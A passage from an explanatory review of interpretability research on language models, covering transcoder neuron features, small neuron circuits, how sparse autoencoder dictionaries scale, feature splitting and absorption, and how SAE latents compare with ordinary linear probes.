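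Neuron features are a minority of the dictionary, but they fire more than ten times as often as the rest. In the late layers of Gemma models, their share of the dictionary rises from 5.9% at 1 billion parameters to 37.1% at 27 billion, and their share of all feature activations rises from 57.9% to 82.8%. Most of the feature activations a transcoder user sees in these layers are therefore effectively neuron activations.

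The remaining features are also less reliable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With 256,000 features, about 20,400 reappeared in the second run, and 12,600 of these were neuron features. With a million features, the number that reappeared rose only to 22,000, though more than half of those were not neuron features. They also compared how the transcoder and the real layer respond to small changes in the input. The similarity was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, about the same for its neuron features alone, and 0.05 for all the others.

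Learned features still outperform neurons on specific phrases. For each of 1,500 two-token phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski selected the best transcoder feature and the best neuron. The text that most strongly activated the feature contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost none for the neuron. Yet the neurons had a mean AUC of 0.988, so a high AUC was misleading here, as it was for "social security" in Pythia. Transcoders can also isolate a concept that is spread over a few neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, the colour red activated three polysemantic neurons, and some transcoder features combined two to four neurons into a clear "red".

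The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Templeton and colleagues took latents from the middle of the residual stream, which mixes contributions from many layers, while neuron features belong to a single MLP layer and become common only in the second half of the model. Neuron features fire about a third as often as their neurons, which would lower a correlation between the two measured over ordinary text. Shabalin and Piotrowski also reproduce the gap in interpretability, finding neurons about as clear as transcoder features at their strongest activations but less clear over their whole range.

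Neurons look like the better unit for studying the form of a verb, which Llama determines largely in its last layers, because they need no extra training and give circuits just as small. This conclusion doesn't extend to rare phrases or early layers.

### Nine neurons after "there"

The 200 neurons were identified using sentences built from templates. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines whether small groups of neurons also recur in ordinary text. The researchers ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts without deciding in advance what to look for. For each prompt, they recorded the five neurons with the highest attribution in each layer, then grouped neurons that appeared together more often than expected by chance.

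One of the groups, made up of nine neurons in different layers, controls whether the model writes "is" or "are" after "there". After "Ten cards are put into five envelopes so that there", the model gives almost all the probability to "are", but when the nine neurons are set to zero, it gives "is" a probability of 65%. Another nine neurons, all in the first seven layers, detect the plural ending "-s". Without them, the model's top continuation of "Finally, some NGOs" changes from "are" to "leaders", as if the word were "NGO".

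Nine neurons is far fewer than 200, but the two counts come from different tests. Shilov and colleagues intervene only at the last token and only in layers that contain members of the group, so everything else in the model keeps working, including neurons at earlier words that may have encoded the plural. They also leave unchanged a few neurons that matter for a large share of all prompts. The test of the 200-neuron circuit replaced the values of all other neurons with averages, at every position and in every layer.

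Shilov and colleagues looked most closely at a group of six neurons that makes the model continue "an" with a word starting with a vowel. They measured the damage by KL divergence, which is 0 if the next-token probabilities don't change. With all other neurons in the six layers switched off, except the spared ones, the divergence was 0.06. Switching off the six as well raised it to 4.56, and restoring a single neuron, in layer 14, brought it down to 0.68. Yet removing any one of the six from the full group, including that one, had almost no effect. A search for individually necessary neurons would therefore have found none in this group, although the group is essential. Other groups depend more on single neurons. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, losing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

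These groups explained at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for randomly shuffled groups. The other 90% may have no small group, or the method may have missed it.

### The same neurons every time?

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tests two properties that faithfulness and completeness don't cover. A circuit is *consistent* if the same units recur across examples of a task, and *specific* if removing it hurts performance on its own task more than removing another task's circuit does. The tests used 1,000 examples of each of six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models of up to 4 billion parameters.

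For each example, they took the top 10% of units by attribution. The task's circuit consists of the units that appear in at least half of these sets. They measured consistency as the average share of an example's set that belongs to the task's circuit. The specificity gap is the drop in accuracy from removing the task's own circuit, minus the average drop from removing the circuits of the other five. They did all this for neurons and for larger components, namely attention heads and whole MLP blocks:

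| Units | Attribution | Consistency (median) | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Large components recur because nearly every task needs them, so finding them reveals little about any one task. Neurons are more specific to a task, but most of those that matter for one addition problem don't matter for the next. Li and Subramani tested SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B and found them much like neurons, both in how specific they are and in how little they recur.

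The low consistency of neurons doesn't refute the circuit for verb agreement, which was not one of the six tasks. Ten percent of the neurons in these models is 23,000 to 35,000, over 100 times the size of that circuit, and many of them probably have tiny effects that vary at random. Neurons remained less consistent than components at every size tested, but even the smallest size, 1%, is more than 2,000 neurons. Removing the 4% that did recur usually caused a large drop in accuracy.

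The two attribution methods disagreed about which neurons to include, which complicates counting them. For the same task, only 16% of the neurons selected by at least one method were selected by both.

Searches that find different units may still have found the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched five Pythia models for circuits, which they defined as sets of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks, using prompts with rare, common or mixed tokens. When the task was to copy a token from earlier in the prompt, rare and common tokens gave visibly different circuits. Repeating the search with the same kind of token also gave different circuits. But connections found only with one kind of token also helped with the others, and a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance in all but the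 smallest model. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement had the same outcome in all five models.

Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable circuits. They also show that the choice of test can easily inflate a circuit's measured accuracy, which rose by up to 85 percentage points when they kept every outgoing connection of the selected components instead of only the selected connections.

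They didn't test individual neurons, but the six neurons for "an" can replace one another in much the same way. The 200 neurons for verb agreement are therefore best understood as one set that is sufficient for agreement. Another search might return a different set of similar size, and far more neurons in Llama could carry some information about singular and plural.

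## London boroughs and the size of a feature dictionary

Nearly every search so far began with labelled examples of a concept. With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), training produces the latents first, and people then look at what they respond to. This avoids labelling examples of every concept, but it only helps with concepts that have a latent, so the amount of work depends on how large the dictionary has to be.

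Templeton and colleagues found that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of London's boroughs, but their largest dictionary, with 34 million latents, had features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two layers. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into one number $f_i$ for each of $F$ latents. The decoder tries to rebuild $x$ by adding up the latents' directions in proportion to those numbers:

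$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $e_i$ is the direction that latent $i$ reads, $d_i$ is the direction it writes, and $b_i$ and $c$ are constants. Training adjusts all of them to minimize the average of

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|d_i\| .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total activation, which pushes most latents to zero. This penalty includes the length of $d_i$ because it could otherwise be made small by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions. In the Claude dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token.

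The triangle of French, code and contracts shows how this can find concepts without labels. A text that is only code gives the activations (−0.5, 0.87). A dictionary whose entries point both ways along each neuron's axis can rebuild these activations exactly, but it needs two latents, at 0.5 and 0.87, for a total of 1.37. A dictionary with an entry for the code direction needs only one latent, at 1. The same is true for contracts, while French needs one latent at 1 with either dictionary. If most texts contain one concept at a time, the penalty is therefore lower for a dictionary with the three concept directions.

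However, the loss doesn't measure whether people can interpret the latents. Templeton and colleagues call it a proxy for interpretability, and they don't know how best to balance its two terms. The penalty also shrinks activations that should be large. Later designs avoid this shrinkage. A *TopK* SAE keeps the $k$ largest latents, sets the others to zero and drops the penalty. A *JumpReLU* SAE sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold.

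The dictionary's activation function affects how much computation it takes to read one concept. With ReLU or JumpReLU, reading one latent takes as much computation as reading a linear probe, but TopK requires computing all the other latents to know whether this one is among the largest.

A dictionary needs to be built only once, and finding a useful latent in it often takes only a few well-chosen prompts. Templeton and colleagues compared some latents with mean-difference probes built from the same few examples. They couldn't interpret any of the probes from the texts that activated them most, and most of the probes failed to steer the model as expected. These probes used only a few examples per concept, far fewer than the million labels that Wu and Wei used for truth. A dictionary can also reveal concepts that nobody thought to label. While studying deception, Templeton and colleagues found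 a latent for internal conflict, which they say they might not have predicted.

### Looking for a borough

To decide whether a concept had its own feature, Templeton and colleagues gave the model a short phrase, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman". They had Claude 3 Sonnet explain what activated each of the five latents with the highest activations on the last token. A person then judged whether an explanation named the concept, or part of it, as the most important thing about the latent. An explanation like "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would have failed, while "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would just have passed.

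This procedure can err in both directions. A borough would count as missing if its latent ranked sixth or had a poor explanation. An explanation can also describe a latent's strongest activations correctly but leave out other things the latent responds to. The procedure also doesn't check whether a latent fires every time its concept appears, and some latents don't.

Sixty percent of the 32 boroughs is about 19. Templeton and colleagues infer that the model has many more features than they found, since it can also name dozens of streets in many parts of the city. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. The model can list the boroughs, so it must store their names somewhere, but its middle layer may not have a separate direction for each.

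### One over the number of alive latents

The boroughs are a single example, so the team ran a more systematic test on chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. They took 100 to 200 concepts with unambiguous one-word names from each category and counted how often each name occurred in text similar to the SAE's training data. Frequently mentioned elements nearly always had a feature, and rarely mentioned ones did not.

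The important quantity turned out to be the number of latents that actually work. Many latents in a large dictionary never fire. Templeton and colleagues called a latent *dead* if it was inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens, and *alive* otherwise. In each dictionary, a concept became more likely than not to have a feature at a frequency slightly below one over the number of alive latents:

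| Latents | Dead | Alive | Frequency at which a concept has even odds of a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | Slightly below 1 in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | Slightly below 1 in 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | Slightly below 1 in 12 million |

The threshold was similar for all four categories. When the team multiplied each frequency by the number of alive latents, the results for the three dictionaries fell roughly on one S-shaped curve.

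Zipf's law may explain this, as Templeton and colleagues suggest. In many collections, the $n$th most common item is about $1/n$ as frequent as the most common one. If a dictionary of $N$ alive latents covers roughly the $N$ most common concepts, the rarest of them has a frequency proportional to $1/N$.

The rule rests on three dictionaries for one layer of one model, and the frequencies are rough. The team searched for each name with a space on either side, which counts the verb "lead" as the metal and misses every name followed by a comma. The SAE's training text also closely resembled the model's own, so it is unclear which of the two matters. A rare element might lack a feature because it seldom appeared in the SAE's training text or because the model never learned it well.

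The count of alive latents may be too low, because a latent counts as dead if it does not fire for 10 million tokens. A latent that fires on average once in 12 million tokens has a 43% chance of being counted as dead. Some of the 22 million dead latents in the largest dictionary may therefore have been working latents for rare things.

### A dictionary for one concept in a billion tokens

If the rule holds at larger sizes, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion alive latents. Anthropic hasn't published the width of Claude 3 Sonnet, but *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of public SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, gives the widths of those models. Qwen3.5-27B has 27 billion parameters, 64 layers and a residual stream of 5,120 dimensions.

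Each latent has one direction to read and one to write, so it needs $2 \times 5{,}120 = 10{,}240$ weights. For a billion latents, that comes to

$$10^9 \times 10{,}240 \approx 10.2 \text{ trillion parameters},$$

or about 380 times as many as the model has. This dictionary would cover one layer. If 65% of its latents were dead, as in the largest Claude dictionary, it would need 2.9 billion latents and 29 trillion parameters to have a billion alive.

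Computing all the latents for one token would take about 5 trillion multiplications, roughly 190 times as many as running the model. Almost all of that computation goes into finding the right latent, since someone who already knew which one to read would need only 5,120 multiplications (with ReLU or JumpReLU).

Templeton and colleagues point out that if an SAE has to see a concept some fixed number of times to learn it, the training data must also grow in proportion to the number of latents. They think their 34 million latents probably fall short of the full set of features by orders of magnitude. They estimate that finding all the features in all the layers with current methods would take much more computation than training the model did.

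### Missing features and missing information

A borough without its own feature can still be readable from a combination of other features. Templeton and colleagues give the example of a dictionary with one feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York state. Together, the two identify New York City, though neither represents it alone. Gurnee and colleagues described similar combinations of neurons.

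A concept might also be represented in the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. The Claude dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance, which leaves up to 35% unexplained. A linear probe takes the activations themselves as input, so it can use that part too. But it would need labelled texts about each missing borough, which the dictionary was supposed to make unnecessary.

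The 60% figure describes the dictionary more than the model. It limits what people can find by browsing latents, but it is little evidence of how many activations a probe built for Barking or Bexley would need.

### One San Francisco feature, then two, then eleven

In larger dictionaries, some of the extra latents divide an existing concept into more specific features, which researchers call *feature splitting*. The 1-million-latent dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the 4-million one had two and the 34-million one had eleven. The features in the larger dictionaries were each more specific than the original and close to it in direction. Other extra latents represented new concepts. For example, the two larger dictionaries had a group of features for earthquakes, while the smallest had no similar features.

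Splitting an existing feature can lower the average loss more than adding a latent for another borough. Suppose San Francisco comes up once in 10,000 tokens, and a more specific latent lowers the loss by 0.01 each time. The average reduction is one millionth per token. A new latent for a borough that comes up once in 20 million tokens might lower the loss by 1 each time, but its average reduction would be only a twentieth as large.

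Splitting can also produce latents for combinations that the network doesn't treat as a unit. In the triangle, a text with both French and code gives (0.5, 0.87). If each latent reads and writes its concept's direction, both activate at half strength and together rebuild only half the vector. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is 0.35. A separate entry for "French and code" rebuilds the vector exactly with one latent at 1, for a loss of 0.1. If such texts are common enough and the dictionary has room, training will favour adding that entry. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) lists as an open question whether SAEs for real models learn spurious combinations like this, as they do in toy models.

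Because of splitting, the number of latents needed to read San Francisco depends on the dictionary. One latent is enough in the small dictionary, but a reader who wants to find every mention may have to combine eleven in the large one. A dictionary can also use many latents for a single graded quantity, such as position along a line.

A larger dictionary isn't always better in practice. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 latents on Qwen3-1.7B and tested how well the model worked when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the real activations. For attention outputs, the larger dictionary gave less stable results across layers at the same number of active latents. The researchers suggest feature splitting as a possible cause but didn't test it.

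However, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found little sign that splitting ruins single latents as predictors of concepts. They looked for the single latent that best predicted each of 61 yes-or-no concepts, such as sentiment and the language of a text. In GPT-2 small, these predictions generally improved as the dictionary grew. The concepts are broad, so the predictions should have become worse if splitting were the main effect of a larger dictionary.

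One response is to train dictionaries of several sizes at once. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) describes *Matryoshka* SAEs, which nest the smaller dictionaries inside the larger ones. The smaller dictionaries tend to hold broad concepts that many texts share, and the larger ones add specific concepts. A reader could then take San Francisco from a small dictionary and its districts from a larger one. McDougall and colleagues trained the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries this way, but they list whether this resolves splitting as an open question.

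### OpenAI's scaling laws for GPT-4

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained a TopK dictionary with 16 million latents on GPT-4 in 2024, using 40 billion tokens. They read the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the model. Only 7% of the latents were dead, compared with up to 90% in tests without precautions. Most of the improvement came from two changes. Each latent began training with the same direction for reading and writing, and an extra loss term trained dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error. Dead latents therefore seem largely preventable. If 7% were dead, a dictionary would need 1.08 billion latents to have a billion alive, instead of 2.9 billion.

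They also fitted a law for the reconstruction error of GPT-4 dictionaries, relative to always guessing the average activation. With 32 active latents per token, it works out to

$$L(n) \approx 1.49\, n^{-0.163} + 0.20 ,$$

where $n$ is the number of latents. The error is 0.36 for a million latents and 0.30 for 16 million. Extended to a billion, the law gives 0.25. No dictionary would get below 0.20 without more active latents, perhaps because some of the activations are unstructured noise.

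A 60-fold increase in dictionary size thus removes only about a sixth of the error, though by the frequency rule it would add tens or hundreds of millions of rarer concepts. Rare concepts hardly affect the reconstruction error because it is an average over tokens, so a low error is weak evidence that a dictionary covers a rare concept.

The reconstruction looks worse in tests that put it back into the model. When the 16-million-latent reconstruction replaced the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. The same dictionary scored 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares the damage from using the reconstruction with the damage from setting the activations to zero. Gao and colleagues consider that measure too lenient, because zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

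Larger language models also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) concluded that a full map of a frontier model might take billions or trillions of features.

### How much data a dictionary needs

For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to finish training grew as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the size of the dictionary, so doubling the dictionary took 57% more tokens. They noted that this trend can't continue forever, because each latent would end up with almost no examples to learn from.

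In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) separated the number of different activations an SAE sees from the number of training steps, which this count combines. They trained dictionaries of four sizes on activations from the middle of Llama-3.1 8B, keeping total training fixed while varying how often the SAE reused stored activations. With enough different activations, repeating them worked almost as well as collecting new ones and cut storage by a factor of 8 to 64 in many of the runs.

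The number of different activations needed grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size. A dictionary of 16,000 latents needed 20 to 40 million and one of 128,000 needed 160 to 320 million, or about 1,200 to 2,400 per latent in both cases. At that rate, a billion latents would need 1.2 to 2.4 trillion different activations, though this extrapolates to a dictionary more than 7,000 times the size of the largest one tested.

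Repetition also can't help with a concept that is absent from the stored activations. As Koriagin and colleagues explain, if a concept has probability $p$ of occurring in each of $U$ independent samples, the chance that it never occurs is $(1-p)^U$. For a concept found once in a billion tokens, a store of 320 million activations has a 73% chance of not containing it. Koriagin and colleagues use explained variance to decide when the store is large enough, but such a rare concept barely affects that measure. Their savings hold for common concepts, but someone looking for a rare one needs the larger store.

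### Dictionaries and costs since 2024

The large public releases of 2025 and 2026 put more effort into covering many layers than into very large dictionaries:

| Source | Model | Largest dictionary | Where it reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million latents | One middle layer |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | 16 million | One late layer |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, up to 27 billion parameters | 1 million | Four layers (256,000 latents in the others) |
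| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3.5-27B | 80,000 | All 64 layers |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | 65,000 | All layers, at three points in each |

Anthropic's dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features, is the closest in size to the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, introduced the method it uses, a transcoder whose features can write to the outputs of several layers. Its features cover the whole model instead of one layer.

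If the frequency rule carries over to other models, an 80,000-latent dictionary has separate latents only for concepts that occur at least once in roughly 80,000 tokens. Even at that size, one set of 64 dictionaries covering every layer of Qwen3.5-27B has about 54 billion parameters, twice as many as the model.

Google DeepMind (2024) used about 15% as much computation for the first Gemma Scope as it took to train Gemma 2 9B, and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. Google DeepMind (2025) reported storing about 110 petabytes of data for Gemma Scope 2, which it believed was the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab.

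Reading a single layer takes far fewer resources, even in a very large model. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting 3 billion activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters. At the speed Goodfire reached, ten machines with eight GPUs each could collect them in six hours, and the compressed activations took up 33 terabytes. Goodfire trained an SAE on them and used its features to steer the model's reasoning, but doesn't give the size of the dictionary. At the rate Koriagin and colleagues found, 3 billion activations would be enough for 1.2 to 2.5 million latents.

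At the same rate, a billion latents would take 400 to 800 such collections, or 100 to 200 days on those ten machines. A large company could afford that. Training the dictionary would be much harder. Without shortcuts, one pass over 1.2 trillion activations with 10.2 trillion parameters would take as much computation as training a 27-billion-parameter model on about 460 trillion tokens, and the resulting dictionary would cover only one layer.

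## Words that begin with S and features that miss them

Even when a concept has its own latent, that latent may not fire on every example. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found latents that seem to detect a concept reliably but don't fire on some obvious examples. They studied a simple concept, the first letter of a word, in Gemma 2-2B, using the public Gemma Scope dictionaries of 16,000 and 65,000 latents. A program can label the first letter of every word without error, so the misses are easy to find.

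### The latent that skips "short"

For each letter, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe on the residual stream at the word's token, then picked the latent whose reading direction was most similar to the probe's. In one dictionary for layer 3, the latent for S has an F1 of 0.81, and most people who saw the words that activate it would label it "starts with S". But it doesn't activate on "short", even though the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can name its first letter.

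A different latent fires on "short" and variants such as "SHORT". Its writing direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the S latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the stream. The model relies on this S component. Setting the "short" latent to zero hurt the model's answer far more than zeroing any other latent, and the damage disappeared when the researchers first removed the S component from the latent.

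They call this *feature absorption*, because the specific latent has absorbed part of the general one. Absorption is harder to deal with than ordinary feature splitting. In one case of splitting, a dictionary has one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". A sparse probe clearly improves when it can use both latents, so a researcher can easily find them. Absorption instead leaves exceptions scattered over individual words.

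### Why silence lowers the loss

An example with two concepts shows why training produces these gaps. Let $s$ and $t$ be perpendicular unit vectors, where $s$ is the direction for "starts with S" and $t$ is the direction for the word "short". The activations for "sun" are $s$, and those for "short" are $s + t$, because "short" also starts with S.

The natural dictionary has one latent that reads and writes $s$ and another that reads and writes $t$. In the absorbing dictionary, the first latent reads $s - t$ and writes $s$, while the second reads $t$ and writes $s + t$. On "short", the first latent's reading is $(s - t) \cdot (s + t) = 1 - 1 = 0$, so it does not activate, and the second latent writes both directions.

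| | Natural dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Latents on "sun" | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Latents on "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Total activation on "short" | 2 | 1 |

Both dictionaries rebuild every word perfectly, but the absorbing one has a smaller penalty. In a text with 100 S-words, 10 of them "short", its total activation is 100 instead of 110. The reduction is smaller under the Claude dictionaries' penalty, which also counts the length of the writing direction (1.41 for $s + t$), but the penalty for each "short" still falls from 2 to 1.41.

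Chanin and colleagues prove that partial absorption helps too. If the first latent reads $s - \delta t$ and the second writes $t + \delta s$, for any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the reconstruction stays perfect and the average total activation is

$$p_{\text{short}}\,(2 - \delta) + p_{\text{other S}} ,$$

where the two $p$'s are the frequencies of "short" and of all other S-words. Every increase in $\delta$ lowers this, so training pushes towards full absorption as long as "short" occurs at all.

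Small experiments gave the same result. An SAE trained on four artificial concepts recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one concept could occur only together with another, more general one, the general concept's latent went silent whenever the specific concept was present. Dropping the sparsity penalty didn't prevent this, because a TopK-style SAE limits how many latents can fire, so silencing one lets another fire. When the strength of the general concept varied, its latent often fired weakly, for example at 0.22 instead of 1, rather than going silent.

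### How often it happens, and what a detector misses

To measure absorption in real dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the main latents for the letter. They counted a word only if another latent was aligned with the probe and had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. The absorption rate is the number of counted words divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly.

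Absorption occurred in every dictionary tested, including hundreds of public ones. The rate was higher in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents per token, and varied widely between letters. The measured rate is probably too low, because the count leaves out latents that fire weakly and cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. The count also stops at layer 17 of 26, because by then attention has moved information about the first letter away from the word's own token.

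No dictionary's latents matched the linear probes. The best latents had high precision and low recall when few latents were active per token, and low precision and high recall when many were. Low recall from absorption is a particular problem for anyone using a single latent as a detector, because the misses are systematic. The S latent will miss "short" every time, however much text is tested, and a list of its strongest activations won't show the words it misses. This matters little for spelling, but Chanin and colleagues point out that a latent for deception or bias could have similar gaps. Catching every S-word would take the main latent plus all the latents that have absorbed part of it, which the team found by comparison with a probe trained on labels.

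Absorption probably limits control as well. The team switched off the latent for a word's true first letter and switched on the latent for another letter, to see whether the model would name the new one. In layers 7 to 9 this worked fairly well on average, but it changed the model's answer completely for some words and had no effect on others.

### Latents against ordinary probes on 113 tasks

A probe that combines several latents might make up for the gaps in any one of them. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using Gemma 2-9B and 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a tweet is happy. They chose the 16 or 128 latents whose mean activation differed most between the two classes and fitted a linear probe on them. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression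 and a small neural network, applied directly to the residual stream after layer 20.

The comparison simulates a researcher who can choose among methods but can't see the test results. For each task, the researcher picks the method with the best AUC on validation data and then measures it on the test data. When SAE probes were among the options, they had the best validation AUC on 14 of the 113 tasks. But adding them slightly lowered the average test score, so some of those 14 choices were mistakes.

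Kantamneni and colleagues had expected latents to help more in difficult conditions, since a probe using a dictionary of meaningful units should need fewer examples. They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, made one class as rare as 5%, and randomly mislabeled up to half of the training examples. SAE probes brought no average improvement in any of these conditions.

They also did poorly on eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts. In one task, a single latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English. The AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations because the latent, despite its broader label, doesn't fire on the French phrase at all.

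For three of these tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues tried to improve the probe by removing irrelevant latents. One language model described each of the eight top latents, and another ranked the descriptions by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUC on the new texts by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for a task about whether a sentence answers a question. For the third task, telling whether a historical figure was a politician, they conclude that the probe needs all eight latents. They report that pruning increased the AUC by 0.077 on this task, which contradicts their conclusion, so they probably meant a decrease. This dictionary may therefore spread "politician" over several latents, although one task with eight candidates is weak evidence.

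When SAE probes used each latent's activation at the last token, they beat ordinary last-token probes on 2.2% of tasks. That share rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. It fell to 8.7% once the comparison included ordinary probes that also used the whole text and learned which tokens to weight.

Latents did have an advantage with mislabelled data. In a dataset of sentences marked as grammatical or not, three language models voted on which labels seemed wrong. On those sentences, a single latent for ungrammatical text did better than logistic regression. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that probing is only a proxy for usefulness, and that even a perfect dictionary might help a probe very little. The simpler probe usually did better on concepts with labels, but these results don't rule out using SAEs to find concepts nobody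 has thought to label.

### What random dictionaries can do

A latent that predicts a concept well might seem to show that training found the concept in the network. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this inference with dictionaries that were partly random. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma 2-2B, along with three handicapped versions:

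- In the *frozen decoder* version, the writing directions are random and never change.
- In the *frozen encoder* version, the reading directions are random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the writing directions.
- In the *soft-frozen decoder* version, each writing direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

They then looked for the single latent that best predicted concepts such as a person's profession, the language of a text or the topic of a news story. With about 225 active latents per token, the fully trained dictionary had an accuracy of 0.70, where guessing gives 0.50. The frozen decoder version also scored 0.70, and the frozen encoder version scored 0.65. Across all settings, the handicapped versions scored at most 0.07 lower than the fully trained one.

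Random latents can do so well because the dictionary is so large. In a space of thousands of dimensions, random directions overlap slightly with any given concept's direction, some more than others. Suppose the accuracies of random latents on a concept are spread around 50% with a standard deviation of 4 points. Only about one latent in 44 would exceed 58%, but the best of 73,728 independent ones would reach about 67%. That latent would keep its accuracy on new texts because the overlap is real, but its accuracy wouldn't show that the dictionary had learned the concept.

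Of the three versions, the frozen encoder is the fairest test of whether reading a concept requires learned directions, and it kept three-quarters of the trained dictionary's advantage over guessing. With a frozen decoder, training still adjusts the directions that the latents read, which determine when a latent fires. The soft-frozen version has more freedom than it seems to, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with some other direction, which is a close match in 2,304 dimensions.

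Other measures separate trained dictionaries from random ones more clearly. In one design with about 160 active latents, the fully trained dictionary explained 85% of the variance, against 58% with a frozen decoder and 60% with a frozen encoder. The fully frozen versions were also worse at editing facts through latents, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language Parisians speak, but the soft-frozen version did about as well as the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the usual tests, not a judgment of SAEs, and suggest that new designs should be required to beat these baselines.

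### Measuring how far concepts overlap

Dictionaries can also be evaluated by how much their latents mix concepts. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) lists the 80 units with the highest mean activation for each concept in a dataset, then calculates the share of all listed units that appear in every concept's list. For four parts of speech in Gemma 2-2B, this share was around 38% for the coordinates of the model's residual stream and about 18% for the latents of a 16,000-latent dictionary. A dictionary with 65,000 latents had less overlap than the smaller one on all five datasets.

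A shared unit may still respond to each concept at a different level, as the work on activation ranges suggested. Fereidouni and colleagues therefore also compared the full distribution of each unit's activations across concepts. Their separability score is 0 if the distributions are identical for all concepts and 1 if they don't overlap. On a dataset with 14 categories of encyclopedia entries, the average score was 0.41 for the coordinates, 0.62 for the small dictionary and 0.68 for the large one. The gain was smaller on emotions, where the score rose from 0.32 for the coordinates to 0.43 for the small dictionary and 0.45 for the large one.

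These gains probably overstate the benefit of a dictionary. Coordinates of the stream are a weak comparison because they have no built-in meaning. The score also counts a unit as perfectly separated if it fires for only one concept, which a rarely active latent can do by chance. In a practical test, the team erased concepts by weakening each activation according to how likely it was to come from the target concept. Latents allowed more selective erasure than coordinates in 38 of 40 comparisons. When the team set the units to zero instead, latents were better in only 19 of 40.

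Neither measure would detect absorption. A "starts with S" latent that ignores "short" still keeps S-words apart from other words whenever it fires.

### Different seeds, different features

An SAE starts training from random weights, and those weights affect which latents it learns. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data with the same settings can learn substantially different dictionaries (cited in *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026). The pairs of transcoders in Shabalin and Piotrowski's study had the same problem. A researcher who finds no latent for a concept may therefore only need to train another SAE, and one who does find a latent can't assume it is a basic unit of the network.

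Choi and colleagues suspected that the encoder partly caused the problem. It estimates all the activations in one step, and training then adjusts the dictionary to fit those estimates. In an artificial test, they kept a trained dictionary fixed and searched for the best activations for each input. For a ReLU dictionary, this raised the correlation with the true activations from 0.83 to 0.98, provided the dictionary was good.

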